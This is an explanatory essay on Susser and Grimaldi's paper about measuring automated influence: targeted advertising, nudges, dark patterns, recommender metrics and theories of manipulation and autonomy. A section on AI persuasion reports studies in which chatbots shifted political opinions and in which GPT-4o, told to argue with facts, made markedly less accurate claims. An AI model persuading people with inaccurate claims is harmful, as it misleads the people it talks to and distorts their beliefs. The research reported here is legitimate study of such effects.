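# Daniel Susser and Vincent Grimaldi on measuring automated influence

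## What the paper argues

*Measuring Automated Influence* (2021), a conference paper by Daniel Susser and Vincent Grimaldi, is about technologies designed to change what people think, want and do, such as targeted advertisements and recommendation feeds. It argues that researchers mostly test whether these technologies work, and so neglect effects that matter morally whether or not the technologies work.

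The paper is a survey and a research agenda, with no new data. Susser and Grimaldi compare a selection of empirical studies with the concerns that ethicists, lawyers and policymakers have raised about privacy, autonomy, people's finances and people's beliefs. They then propose questions for empirical researchers and argue for what those researchers should measure. They say their review is not comprehensive, so the paper can't be read as an estimate of how common any of these harms is. A footnote mentions a fuller review in progress.

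### The terms

Susser and Grimaldi use "influence" to mean intervening to change someone's beliefs, desires, emotions or behaviour. A friend's advice and a billboard both count. Automated influence uses machine learning or AI to tailor influence to individuals at scale. A shopkeeper can learn the tastes of a few regulars, and a television advertisement can reach millions of strangers, but automation lets a company do both at once.

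Targeted advertising either chooses which people see an advertisement or alters the advertisement to suit the viewer. In *Understanding Facebook's Business Model* (2019), Mark Zuckerberg gave the example of people who like pages about gardening and live in Spain. Facebook puts them into a category, and advertisers pay to reach it. The simplest version, contextual advertising, shows advertisements for tents to someone searching for tents, which requires no profile of that person. At the other extreme, advertisers guess at a person's psychology, and show "Recommended by experts" to one shopper and "Only one left in stock!" to another.

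A digital nudge steers a choice through the design of a screen or device, without removing any options or changing their costs much. A fitness watch that suggests a walk after lunch is an example. Dark patterns, which Susser and Grimaldi treat under the same heading, are interfaces that confuse or trick people into choices they would not otherwise make. A familiar example is the free trial that asks for a credit card and turns into a paid subscription, in the hope that many customers will forget to cancel.

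Recommender systems choose and rank items for a user, as when Netflix suggests a film. Engineers built them mainly to help people find things, but a company can also tune the ranking to serve its own interests. Amazon, for example, favours its private-label products, and a shopper may well take the resulting list for neutral advice.

Susser and Grimaldi define autonomy as the capacity for independent decision-making. An autonomous person is still influenced, as everyone is, but she more or less understands what is influencing her, can reflect on her reasons, and endorses her choices. Rational persuasion doesn't undermine autonomy, because it offers reasons and lets the person decide. Coercion takes the decision away from her, as a robber with a gun does, while manipulation interferes with her reasoning.

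Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) had already considered what sort of interference counts. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence a person's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Influence is covert if the target is unaware of it and could not easily discover it. In their example, an advertisement with a doctor's contact details on a health website is unlikely to manipulate anyone. But the definition gives grounds to condemn a psychiatrist's advertisement shown only to people suspected of having depression, at the hours when they are thought to feel worst.

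Susser and colleagues also argue that the harm of manipulation lies in the process of deciding, not in its outcome. If a well-meaning manipulator steers someone into eating better, that person is healthier but no longer understands his own motives. Other philosophers deny that manipulation has to be hidden. The 2021 argument can still hold if they are right, because it depends only on the weaker claim that a way of influencing people can be harmful in itself.

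### The dispute

Susser and Grimaldi call Shoshana Zuboff's case against the technologies of automated influence perhaps the most urgent, though they don't accept all of it. In a Nesta interview, *Professor Shoshana Zuboff on Surveillance Capitalism Q&A*, the Harvard Business School professor emerita describes an economy in which companies record private experience, use the records to predict behaviour and sell the predictions. She argues that the most reliable predictions come from shaping the behaviour, so firms move from watching people to steering them. She calls the result "instrumentarian power", the power to know and shape what people do for somebody else's ends. One of her examples is a runner who accepts an offer of new shoes while still elated from a long Sunday run.

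The industry replies that people like the service. Zuckerberg wrote that people want relevant advertisements if they are going to see any, and that most users agreed to the use of their data when European law obliged Facebook to ask. He had been a little more guarded the year before, when he acknowledged to Congress that there was "some discomfort" about the use of personal information in advertising (The Intercept, 2018).

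In a nationally representative telephone survey reported in *Americans Roundly Reject Tailored Political Advertising* (2012), Turow, Delli Carpini and colleagues found that 61% of American adults did not want product advertisements tailored to their interests and 86% did not want tailored political advertisements. In a 2009 survey, 66% rejected tailored advertisements, and the share rose to between 73% and 86% once the interviewers explained how marketers gather the data. People behaved similarly when Apple began asking iPhone users whether apps could track them. Only 6% of daily users in the United States said yes, according to an early count in The New York Times' *Americans actually want online privacy. Shocking* (2021).

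None of this strictly refutes Zuckerberg's conditional claim. A person who would rather have no tailored advertisements may still prefer relevant ones if advertisements are coming anyway. But the claim depends mostly on that condition. The digital-rights group EFF called the choice between relevant advertisements and spam a false one, and the tent advertisement shows why, since it is relevant without requiring a dossier.

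Sceptics think both sides have believed the industry's sales talk. Susser and Grimaldi write that some critical scholars and industry watchers are "equally unconcerned" because they think the tools do not work. The paper cites books by the writer Cory Doctorow and by Tim Hwang, a former policy executive at Google, though "unconcerned" describes neither man well.

On its website, Penguin Random House promotes Hwang's *Subprime Attention Crisis* with the claim that online ads mostly don't work. Hwang is more careful. In a 2020 radio interview with Marketplace, *What happens if online advertising is just a big, fat bubble?*, he says that advertising sometimes works, but he doubts that data-driven ads work much better than those on billboards and in magazines. He cites research by the economist Alessandro Acquisti in which targeting made only a small difference. He also wants to ban targeted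 advertising, partly to protect privacy, which suggests that the practice concerns him.

Doctorow's position is similar in this respect. In Pluralistic's *Surveillance Capitalism is just capitalism, plus surveillance* (2020), a summary of his book, he says he shares Zuboff's alarm but rejects her explanation. He argues that technology companies have monopolies, which let them dictate terms to customers and buy policy from governments, but no "mind-control ray". On the podcast Big Tech, he gave the example of advertising cheerleading uniforms to cheerleaders, which finds an audience without controlling anyone's mind. He still considers the files that companies keep on people dangerous, because someone can use them to compromise political opponents. The security expert Bruce Schneier thought the two explanations were compatible, and wrote in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*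 (2020) that the problem was both surveillance and monopoly.

So sceptics who are wholly unconcerned are hard to find in print. Susser and Grimaldi partly concede this when they say that the view appears mostly at conferences and on social media. They want to block the inference that there is nothing to worry about because the tools do not work, and that is worth doing even if few people defend it in print.

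### The argument

Susser and Grimaldi start from the observation that influence in itself is neither good nor bad. Parents, friends, newspapers and accidents shape everyone's beliefs and wishes, sometimes for the better. Showing that a technology influences people therefore doesn't show that anything is wrong with it. According to Susser and Grimaldi, the critics worry about how the technology influences people and whose interests it serves.

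Effectiveness is a different property, the degree to which a technology achieves what its designer or operator wants. That may not be what the user wants. A social media feed might be effective because it keeps people looking at the screen, or because it brings them things they find useful and enriching. Susser and Grimaldi point out that somebody has to say whose goals count before anyone can measure how well the feed works.

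It follows that a technology can be effective but unacceptable, or acceptable but ineffective, so we cannot tell whether it is acceptable by measuring only its effectiveness. An ethical judgment may still have to take effectiveness into account. The argument requires that the two properties vary independently, which we can check by looking for a plausible case of each combination.

An influence can be effective whether or not it is acceptable. Suppose a woman who wants to walk more installs an app that she knows will prompt her, and she walks more. Cass Sunstein, one of the inventors of nudging, holds that a nudge respects autonomy if it closes off no option, puts no significant burden on any choice and aims at the person's own interests. The app's prompts meet these conditions. But Susser and Grimaldi note that many health apps also steer users towards sponsored products without telling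 them. If hers does, she has a complaint, even though the prompts may get her to walk as often as before.

The free trial is an example of influence that is effective and wrong. It works because customers forget to cancel, and the company profits from a purchase they never decided to make. Well-meant manipulation is a harder example. Susser and colleagues hold that it always does some harm, but that a large enough benefit, such as saving a life, can outweigh it. An effective manipulation can therefore be harmful without being wrong on balance.

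Influence that is both ineffective and harmless understandably gets little attention in the literature. The tent advertisement is again an example when a reader of a camping article scrolls past it without noticing, no company has profiled him, and the advertiser has wasted a fraction of a cent. The argument needs this case because without it one might infer from "failed influence can do harm" that all attempts at influence do harm, which would make effectiveness irrelevant in a new way.

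Susser and Grimaldi's case against the sceptics depends most on influence that harms people even when it fails. They rely on *Privacy and Manipulation in the Digital Age* (2019), in which Tal Zarsky, a law professor at the University of Haifa, considers why manipulation might be bad from an economist's point of view. The obvious answer is that it sells people things they do not want, but Zarsky adds that people can lose even when they resist. They spend time and money on ad blockers. An advertisement that dwells on their poor health may leave them stressed. They may also stop trusting the seller, assume that its competitors behave the same way, and leave the market altogether, missing purchases that would have done them good.

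An advertisement that causes stress has influenced someone, since influence here includes changing a person's emotions. "Ineffective" therefore has to mean that the advertisement fails by its operator's standard, even though it can still have plenty of effects. The sceptics use the same standard when they say that the tools do not work.

A more serious worry is that the harm may be small. Zarsky offers reasoning but no figures, and old-fashioned junk mail is irritating too. If irritation were the only harm, a sceptic could dismiss it, but two other harms make that harder. The data collection behind a targeted advertisement takes place whether or not anyone buys, so any wrong done to privacy is complete before the advertisement appears. Doctorow and Hwang agree with the critics on this point. The second harm is to the process of deciding. A false countdown clock may hurry a shopper and distort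 her thinking even if she finally closes the page. That example extends the 2019 account a little, and it has a limit, because a covert appeal that never affects the target's thinking does no process harm, whatever one thinks of the person who tried it. Martin (2022), in *Manipulation, Privacy, & Choice*, goes further and argues that firms threaten people's autonomy merely by being in a position to manipulate them, even before any attempt.

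### What the sceptics keep

Susser and Grimaldi welcome the sceptics' pressure towards more careful scholarship, and they report that the evidence on how well automated influence works is mixed and depends heavily on context. They could concede more without weakening their argument. Some of the gravest fears are about outcomes, that voters will be swayed or shoppers led to overpay, and these harms happen only if the influence succeeds. If the tools are weak, we should worry less about these harms. Zarsky accepts this when it comes to law. He suspects that many attempts at manipulation amount to little more than analysing noise, and thinks that only a substantial risk would probably justify regulating them.

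Susser and Grimaldi do not accept that automated influence is unimportant if it does not work. They also complain that sceptics tend to attack the "mind control" of popular films, when the ethical literature makes narrower claims. They observe that the sceptics' doubts are nearly always about targeted advertising. It is unclear whether the sceptics would say the same of nudges or recommender systems, and a poor record for banner advertisements is weak evidence about a feed that people consult every day.

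The argument also limits what the critics can claim. It shows that influence can do harm without being effective, but not where this happens or how much of it there is. Anyone who accepts the argument can no longer treat a high click rate as proof of manipulation or a low one as proof of innocence.

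## How studies measure whether influence works

A click rate is also a weak measure of effectiveness itself. To know whether an advertisement works, an advertiser has to know what people would have done without it, and nobody can observe the same person both seeing and missing it. Susser and Grimaldi say researchers can rarely estimate this difference well, because people make any given choice for many reasons at once and platforms such as Facebook and Google carefully guard their user data.

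Better access would not be enough, because advertising systems look for people who already seem likely to buy. Those who see an advertisement may well buy more than others even if it has no effect on them. Randomising who sees the advertisement would solve this cleanly, but few online campaigns do so, according to Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*. They re-estimated the effects of 15 randomised Facebook campaigns with the statistical methods that analysts use when they have no randomised data. They found that these methods overestimated effectiveness, and that in half of the studies the estimated percentage increase in purchases was off by a factor of three.

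### What the proxies capture

Most researchers cannot run such experiments, so they measure a proxy for the purchase or vote, such as the click-through rate, which is the share of people shown an advertisement who click on it. This rate records real behaviour, but people may click by accident or out of brief curiosity, and the rate misses people who see an advertisement and buy in a shop later.

Surveys get closer to the decision by asking people whether they intend to buy a product or vote for a candidate. But people can say yes without committing to anything, and their feelings, intentions and actions can differ. Susser and Grimaldi cite a study by Lennart Krotzek in which tailored political appeals improved people's feelings about a candidate but didn't make them more likely to say they would vote for that candidate. Valenzuela and Michelson used turnout records to measure the effect of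 identity appeals on actual voting. Asking how much people would pay for a product makes their answers easier to compare, because each answer is an amount of money, but the question is still hypothetical if nobody has to pay.

Eye-tracking measures whether people look at an advertisement. In *Personally relevant online advertisements*, researchers randomly assigned people to see advertisements that did or did not match their demographic group, and found that matching affected visual attention. They used computer models of what catches the eye to keep the two sets of pictures comparable. But attention doesn't show that an advertisement persuaded someone, since a person may stare at it because it annoys her.

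Studies of health nudges often rely on people's own reports of how much they exercise. These reports cover activity that no device records, but people who know that an app is supposed to get them moving may overstate how much they exercise or how much the app helps. Some researchers therefore also use automatically detected activity or measure weight loss. A platform's owner can easily record exactly how much time users spend on it, but this doesn't show whether they were glad to spend it that way.

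### A large gain on a tiny base

Susser and Grimaldi's most prominent example is a study that measured real purchases. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports three advertising experiments that reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers used Likes, the pages and interests that users had endorsed. From a database that paired users' Likes with their personality test scores, they identified which Likes were typical of introverts ("Stargate") and which of extraverts ("Making People Laugh").

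In the largest experiment they advertised a British beauty retailer to women in both groups. Some of the advertisements suited introverts and others suited extraverts, and each kind went to both audiences. Adding up the published figures gives this result:

| Advertisement | People reached | Purchases | Purchases per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the audience's personality | 1,576,505 | 238 | 151 |
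| Did not match it | 1,553,488 | 152 | 98 |

The relative gain in purchases is 54%, and the absolute gain is 53 purchases per million people, or one extra sale for roughly every 19,000 people reached. The retailer still spent less on advertising per sale when the advertisement matched, about £8 compared with between £10 and £16 when it did not. Susser and Grimaldi are right that rates below 1% can matter when a campaign reaches millions or billions of people.

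Matching had no effect on clicks in this experiment. A researcher who had measured only clicks would have concluded that personality made no difference.

The targeted advertisements were nearly 50% more effective than advertisements written for the opposite personality, which Susser and Grimaldi mistakenly describe as generic. The third experiment did include a generic advertisement, the standard one for a mobile game. Tailoring the wording to the game's mostly introverted audience raised the odds of an installation by only 15%. Because people install games far more readily than they buy cosmetics from an advertisement, this smaller percentage gain came to about 500 extra installations per million people, nearly ten times the number of extra sales in the beauty campaign.

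Dean Eckles and other critics later objected that people had not been randomly assigned to advertisements. Facebook's delivery system selects the people most likely to respond, so it may have shown each version to different kinds of people, even within the same audience. A higher purchase rate could then come from differences between the people rather than the wording. Matz and colleagues showed each advertisement to both audiences, so they could rule out that one was simply better, but this does not answer the objection.

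In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025), Burtch, Moakler and colleagues at Meta, Facebook's parent company, measured whether the audiences compared in advertising experiments differ. They found no meaningful difference in 3,204 "Lift" tests, which compare people eligible to see a campaign with a group from whom Meta withholds it. But across 181,890 A/B tests, which compare versions of an advertisement, the audiences clearly differed. Meta intends this difference because it shows advertisers how each version would perform in practice. Campaign settings can reduce the imbalance, but none is certain to remove it. Advertisers can therefore find out fairly reliably whether a campaign raised sales, but it is still hard to establish on the platform which wording suits which person.

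### Backfires and dark patterns

Tailored messages also reach the wrong people. Susser and Grimaldi describe an experiment by Eitan Hersh and Brian Schaffner with political advertisements aimed at born-again Christians. The advertisements raised support for the candidate among born-again Christians but lowered it by more among everyone else. Flores and Coppock found something similar with advertisements for English-speaking and Spanish-speaking voters.

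Whether targeting helps a campaign therefore depends on how often the campaign guesses right. Suppose an appeal gains 4 points of support in the right audience and loses 6 in the wrong one. The campaign gains support overall only if more than 60% of the people who see the appeal belong to the right audience. An experiment that shows the appeal only to that audience will make the technique look better than it is. The problem persists with newer tools. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), a study of charity appeals by people and by AI, appeals personalised for the wrong sort of reader consistently did worse than generic ones.

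Researchers have studied how common dark patterns are as well as whether they work. A team from Princeton and the University of Chicago analysed about 11,000 shopping websites and found 1,818 instances. One site can contain several, so the share of sites that use them may be lower than one in six. The figure also counts attempts, so it doesn't show how many shoppers fell for them.

Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz ran what seemed to Susser and Grimaldi to be the only controlled experiment on dark patterns at the time. They put a large number of people through an elaborate simulation and found that common dark patterns significantly changed their choices. Like ordinary shoppers, the participants had little reason to be on their guard, because they did not know what the researchers were testing. Estimating how many unwanted purchases dark patterns cause across the web would still require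 knowing how often shoppers encounter each kind.

### From predicted ratings to time on the platform

Engineers who build recommender systems have changed their minds about what success is. Susser and Grimaldi take this history from the anthropologist Nick Seaver. In the early years, engineers judged a system by how accurately it predicted the ratings that users would give to films or other items. Their measure was root mean squared error, or RMSE:

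RMSE = √[ (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − rᵢ)² ]

Here n is the number of ratings, pᵢ is the system's predicted rating for item i, and rᵢ is the user's actual rating. Suppose a system predicts 4, 3 and 5 stars for three films, and the user gives them 5, 3 and 3. The errors are −1, 0 and 2, and their squares add up to 5. Dividing by 3 and taking the square root gives an RMSE of about 1.3 stars. A perfect system would score zero. Squaring the errors makes a two-star miss count four times as much as a one-star miss.

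Susser and Grimaldi treat a low error as a sign that the system delivered what the user wanted. This is roughly right, but a person may give a long documentary five stars and still want a comedy on a Friday night.

Engineers then found it increasingly hard to improve the predictions, and the business model of the internet changed. Measures of engagement replaced RMSE, and a recommendation counted as successful if it kept the user's attention on the platform. Susser and Grimaldi see nothing wrong in principle with engaging people, but they object that companies still describe these systems as giving people what they want, and that users who notice the systems at all believe it. In a 2018 Pew survey, more than half of Facebook users said they did not understand why particular posts appeared in their feeds.

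Susser and Grimaldi ask whose goals define "effective". They leave the question open, but it seems fair to infer that choosing a metric already means taking a side. A researcher who reports that a new ranking kept people on a site for ten more minutes is only describing what happened. If she adds that the new ranking works better, she has adopted the company's goal, and a user who had meant to go to bed might disagree. Asking users afterwards whether they were glad they stayed wouldn't be neutral either, since that ranks their considered judgment above what they chose at the time, though that may still be the right side to take.

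Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *Making Amplification Measurable*, found a similar problem with the claim that algorithms "amplify" certain content. Such a claim compares one ranking with another, and they argue that no baseline is neutral, not even a feed that puts the newest posts first. They prefer to count how often people see an item rather than how often they like or share it, because users have little control over which posts appear. They also note that users in some experiments took three to six months to adapt to a change, so a short test can mislead.

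### What personalisation adds now

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a different message for every reader at almost no cost. Whether researchers find that this makes the messages more persuasive depends a good deal on what they measure.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, reported that messages personalised by AI are more persuasive than generic ones. They had ChatGPT write advertisements and political appeals to suit people's personalities or moral values, and tested them on 1,788 participants. Of 33 effects, 20 were statistically significant. A personalised advertisement for a weekend in Rome raised what people said they would pay by $117 compared with a generic one, but a personalised advertisement for sneakers made no significant difference. In the one experiment they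 had preregistered, participants rated matching messages as more effective but were not significantly more willing to pay. Participants did not have to spend any money in these studies.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) also used ratings as the outcome in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*. They showed people real political advertisements from Facebook, and participants rated an advertisement as more persuasive when it suited their openness to experience.

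Researchers who measured opinions directly have found much less. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 tailor political messages to each reader's demographic details. The messages changed minds, but no more than untailored ones. Teeny and Matz objected that demographic facts are too crude and that psychological data might work better. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, answered that real campaigns have demographic data but seldom psychological profiles, though they agreed that their result did not rule out an effect. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

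In the largest test so far, published in *Science* in December 2025 as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers personalised the conversations in several ways. In the simplest, they gave the model the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it. In others, they also trained models on details such as age and party affiliation.

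Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method of personalising added more than one point. The average conversation moved opinion by about nine points, so personalisation accounted for roughly a twentieth of the effect. Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a plain instruction to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training (the training a developer gives a model after it has learned from text) were 3.5 points apart in how far they moved opinion.

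These results are compatible with the 2024 experiments by Matz and colleagues. People can find a message more persuasive without changing their opinion, and tailoring may help more with messages about holidays than with messages about politics. An effect of less than half a point would also be easy to miss in a smaller study. Hackenburg and colleagues tested models ranging from small open ones to several of the most advanced as of May 2025, and later models may make better use of information about a person.

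Studies from 2026 have not settled whether automated influence works. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in only one of two studies. *Annie, Are You Okay?* found that an AI assistant changed people's decisions when it personalised its advice to their context. In *Personalized to Persuade*, an experiment with 407 people, the cues that affected persuasion had no detectable effect on whether people relied on the assistant, and the paper urges other researchers to measure decisions. *Sensed but Not Told*, published in November, still describes mixed findings and treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes.

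Even a direct measure of opinion change doesn't show whether the claims used to persuade people were true. Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of the models' claims. The most persuasive instruction they tried was to argue with facts, but when they gave it to the newer version of GPT-4o, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

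## Turning ethical concerns into measurable questions

Susser and Grimaldi ask researchers to start from something that matters morally and work towards a measurement, instead of starting from whatever a platform already records. They want more measurements of the kind that check whether a chatbot's claims are true, as well as whether they persuade. They take four concerns from the ethics literature: privacy, autonomy, economic harm and epistemic harm, which means harm to people as knowers. For each, they say what is valuable, describe what would violate it, and ask what a researcher could observe if that happened.

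Economic harm is the simplest example of the procedure. An advertiser can cost people money by getting them to buy things they would not choose on reflection, or by charging them more than they would otherwise pay. A researcher can therefore compare what targeted people pay with what a control group pays. The table paraphrases some of the paper's questions.

| Concern | Questions for researchers |
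|---|---|
| Privacy | Do people understand and agree to the collection of their data? Can they avoid tracking? Do they think the collection suits the context? |
| Autonomy | Do people know that someone is targeting them, why and how? Does the influence exploit their weaknesses? How hard is it to resist? |
| Economic harm | Do targeted people pay more than others? Do they regret or return more purchases? How much time do they spend avoiding the appeals? |
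| Epistemic harm | Do people who get more of their news from recommendations believe more conspiracy theories? Is public debate healthier where fewer people use social media? |

Even the questions about money need some interpretation. Suppose a shopper would pay up to £50 for a lamp that normally costs £30. If a shop guesses this and charges her £48, she loses £18 but may never regret the purchase, in which case a survey of regret wouldn't detect the loss. Comparing prices would reveal it but wouldn't show that the price was unfair, since few passengers object when pensioners pay less for train tickets. Susser and Grimaldi worry that sellers will take more than their fair share of the gains from trade, and researchers can't test this without some view of what a fair share is. They also found very little evidence on the question, because economists had relied almost entirely on theoretical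 models.

The epistemic questions are even harder. People who believe conspiracy theories may seek out feeds that recommend them, so a correlation between the two would not show which came first. Places where few people use social media also differ from other places in their schools, newspapers and politics. Someone also has to decide what "healthier" means, since a town where nobody argues about politics might do well on civility and badly on participation. Susser and Grimaldi report that studies of "filter bubbles", in which personalised feeds show people only what they already agree with, have mostly not found enough reason for serious concern.

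### Two theories of privacy

Susser and Grimaldi point out that people disagree about what privacy is, and that the right question for researchers to ask depends on which definition they use. American law and policy generally treat privacy as a person's right to control information about herself. On this view, a company violates her privacy if it collects her data without her consent, so researchers should ask whether she understood what she agreed to and whether she could have refused.

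The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author of the 2019 article on manipulation, thinks this misunderstands privacy. Under her theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information respects privacy if it follows the shared norms of its setting. On this view, researchers should ask people whether a particular flow of data seems appropriate to its setting.

The two theories can give different answers about the same case. Suppose a woman tells a sleep app about her insomnia, and the app tells a mattress company. If she read the terms and freely agreed to them, she has exercised control over her information. But many people would still think the app should not share what she said about her health with that company. The reverse can happen when a doctor shares a test result with a colleague. The patient may not have explicitly agreed to this, but she would probably expect it.

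Targeting doesn't have to violate contextual integrity. Susser and Grimaldi mention systems that choose advertisements on a person's own computer, without sending her data to anyone else. They also recommend earlier survey research by Kirsten Martin and Nissenbaum on how people understand privacy in different contexts. A weakness of such surveys is that people who are used to tracking may call it appropriate because they no longer expect anything better.

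### Measuring autonomy

Nobody can observe autonomy directly, so Susser and Grimaldi break it into smaller questions. They first ask whether people know that someone is targeting them, what that person or company wants them to do, and how the technology works.

*SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023), a list of reasons why influence may be wrong, distinguishes hiding the intent to influence someone from hiding the means. The two are worth asking about separately. A woman may know that a social media company wants to keep her scrolling, but not that its system does so by showing her posts that are more and more sympathetic to a conspiracy theory. If a researcher asks only whether she knows that the company is trying to influence her, she will say yes. The question may also suggest the answer. It would be better to ask her what decides which posts she sees, and compare her answer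 with how the system works.

Users can't tell a researcher whether a company exploits their weaknesses, because they can't see what it knows about them. Researchers would have to examine the system itself, for example by checking whether it sends more offers to impulsive shoppers late at night. They would also have to decide what counts as a weakness. A lender that advertises to people who are short of money may be exploiting their desperation or offering something they need, and the targeting data could look the same in either case.

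Asking how hard an appeal is to resist is close to asking whether it is effective, but when most people accept an offer, they may simply like it. A researcher could ask subscribers beforehand what they want to do, then count how many of those who wanted to cancel managed to.

Susser and Grimaldi also suggest telling people about the targeting and asking whether they feel used or exploited. The answer is relevant because, on their definition, an autonomous person endorses her choices. But someone may feel used on learning that a company profited from a decision she still thinks was right. A researcher who mentions exploitation first may also lead her to say she feels exploited.

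### One app, two verdicts

Suppose a walking app has 1,000 users, and a survey finds that 300 of them know that the app nudges them and how it does so. The other 700 think it only counts their steps.

Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation must be covert, so the app does not manipulate the 300 users who know what it is doing. It may manipulate the other 700, but we can't tell from the survey whether they could easily have found out. Suppose 200 of them find an explanation in the app's settings as soon as they look, which leaves 500. If the app waits until those 500 are tired and then shames them with their friends' step counts, it manipulates half of its users. If it sends everyone a plain reminder at four o'clock, it exploits no weakness and so manipulates nobody, even though just as many users are unaware of what it is doing.

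Sunstein's three conditions for acceptable nudges, as Susser and Grimaldi state them, do not mention awareness. Users can ignore the app's prompts without any real downside, so whether the app is acceptable depends on whether it is designed to serve their own interests. In the 2016 book that the paper cites, Sunstein says that when a choice affects only the person making it, a nudge should make choosers better off "as judged by themselves". A researcher should therefore ask users whether they want to walk more. If they do, the app meets the conditions for all 1,000 users, even in the version that shames them when they are tired.

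Suppose the app's owner takes a commission from a shoe shop and designs the prompts to send users past it, whether or not the route suits them. The app fails Sunstein's third condition for everyone, including the 300 who know about the arrangement, but the survey result is still 30%.

Sunstein's full view is less permissive than the three conditions suggest. In *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 2* (2025), he accepts that a well-meant nudge can be manipulative and undermine autonomy, certainly if people have not consented to it. He thinks a convincing objection is less likely when a nudge has legitimate ends, is fully transparent and is open to public scrutiny. He might well object to the shaming messages. But if a company published a complete account of its prompts and 70% of its users never read it, it is not obvious whether that would be transparent enough.

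The example supports the inference that studies of influence hide contested assumptions about autonomy, though Susser and Grimaldi do not say this outright. A researcher who reported that the app manipulated 70% of its users would be relying on an unstated theory of manipulation, because the figure measures only awareness.

### Does manipulation take away autonomy?

Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and Online Manipulation*, question an assumption behind several of these measurements. They argue that Susser and colleagues treat manipulation as a loss of autonomy by definition. They think the two may often occur together, but that you have to check each case, just as many bottles are plastic but you have to look at a particular bottle to find out.

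Klenk and Hancock's counterexample is an imaginary app called Breakthrough. Its inventor, Johannes, wants to free people from convention, so the app reminds them of their goals and prompts them to ask where those goals came from. Cordula uses it constantly. She trains for a triathlon and stops seeing several old friends because the friendships now seem merely conventional. She has thought these changes through and endorses them, which makes her autonomous on the accounts that Klenk and Hancock consider. They still think the app has too much influence over her and seems to manipulate her.

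The example is not decisive. Susser and colleagues can deny that Breakthrough manipulates Cordula, since it openly does what she installed it to do. Readers who feel that it does manipulate her may feel this because they doubt that her endorsement is really her own, which means they also doubt her autonomy. But Klenk and Hancock also argue more generally that we can always ask how someone came to endorse her reasons, how she came to accept the grounds for that endorsement, and so on. Manipulation could enter at any point, and hardly anyone would pass a test of autonomy strict enough to exclude it everywhere.

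Klenk and Hancock want researchers to study which experiences make people feel that their autonomy is compromised. The 2021 paper largely does this. But Susser and Grimaldi still treat people's ignorance of targeting as a sign that their autonomy is under threat, which is part of what Klenk and Hancock want tested. A fair test would measure ignorance and autonomy separately. For example, researchers could check whether the walking app's unaware users are worse than the others at explaining why they walk, or at changing their plans when they have good reason to.

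### Manipulation in plain sight

Klenk's later work is a bigger problem for the questions about awareness, because in *(Online) Manipulation* (2022) he denies that manipulation has to be hidden. He borrows the example of a father who keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She clearly sees what he is doing, but feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Klenk adds the example of Zaire, an expert in online marketing who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why they appear, but still begins to doubt her plan not to have children.

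Klenk also finds it odd that a trick should stop being manipulation because its target happens to see through it. He proposes that a manipulator tries to make someone do, think or feel something without caring whether his method shows her any reasons for it. Klenk originally called this carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he now prefers "indifference", because the old word suggested that manipulators were lazy.

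If he is right, the survey of the walking app's users is looking in the wrong place, because what matters is why the designers chose the prompts. Klenk discusses the reminders sent by Headspace, a meditation app. On his definition, they are manipulative if the designers would have used them even if they gave people no reason to be mindful, perhaps because they kept people using the app. (His manuscript states the answer to this test the other way round, which is probably a slip.)

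Susser and Grimaldi care about whose interests an influence serves, but their list includes no question about how designers choose their methods. Researchers could easily add one but might struggle to answer it. If a company tested an informative reminder against an uninformative one and kept whichever got more taps, its records would be better evidence of indifference than anything its users could say. Even then, the ethical question would remain open, because Klenk accepts that, on his account, much ordinary selling is manipulative and that manipulation is not always wrong.

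### Changed values and concentrated power

White (2024), in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, rejects the argument that apps seize people's attention automatically and leave them unable to direct it, which he calls the control argument. He replies that attention also depends on motives, emotions and past rewards, and that most targeted advertisements fail. Citing Hwang, he notes that the first banner advertisements had a click rate of 44% in 1994, compared with less than 1% for banner advertisements now. Click rates are a poor guide to influence, as the beauty campaign showed, but such low rates make it hard to believe that advertisements control people.

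White thinks the harm lies in what people come to value. He borrows the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value capture, in which a simple measure replaces a richer value. Someone who buys a Fitbit to become healthier may end up caring mainly about her step count. She then stops paying attention to anything the count leaves out, such as sleep or diet, which Nguyen calls value collapse. An advertisement can do something similar by tying success to a brand. Like Susser and Grimaldi, White says this doesn't require a click or a sale.

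White's evidence is rather indirect. In one experiment he cites, people learned to associate a colour with winning money, and the colour later slowed them down in a task where it was irrelevant. He admits this is very different from life online. The result is also somewhat at odds with his argument, since people distracted by a colour that no longer matters seem to have lost a little control over their attention.

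The questions in the 2021 paper would probably not detect value collapse. The woman with the Fitbit may know that it nudges her, understand why, and not feel used. To detect a change in her values, a researcher would have to ask what being healthy means to her before she buys the device and again a year later. The researcher would then have to judge whether the change was for the worse, because the woman may just have discovered that she likes walking.

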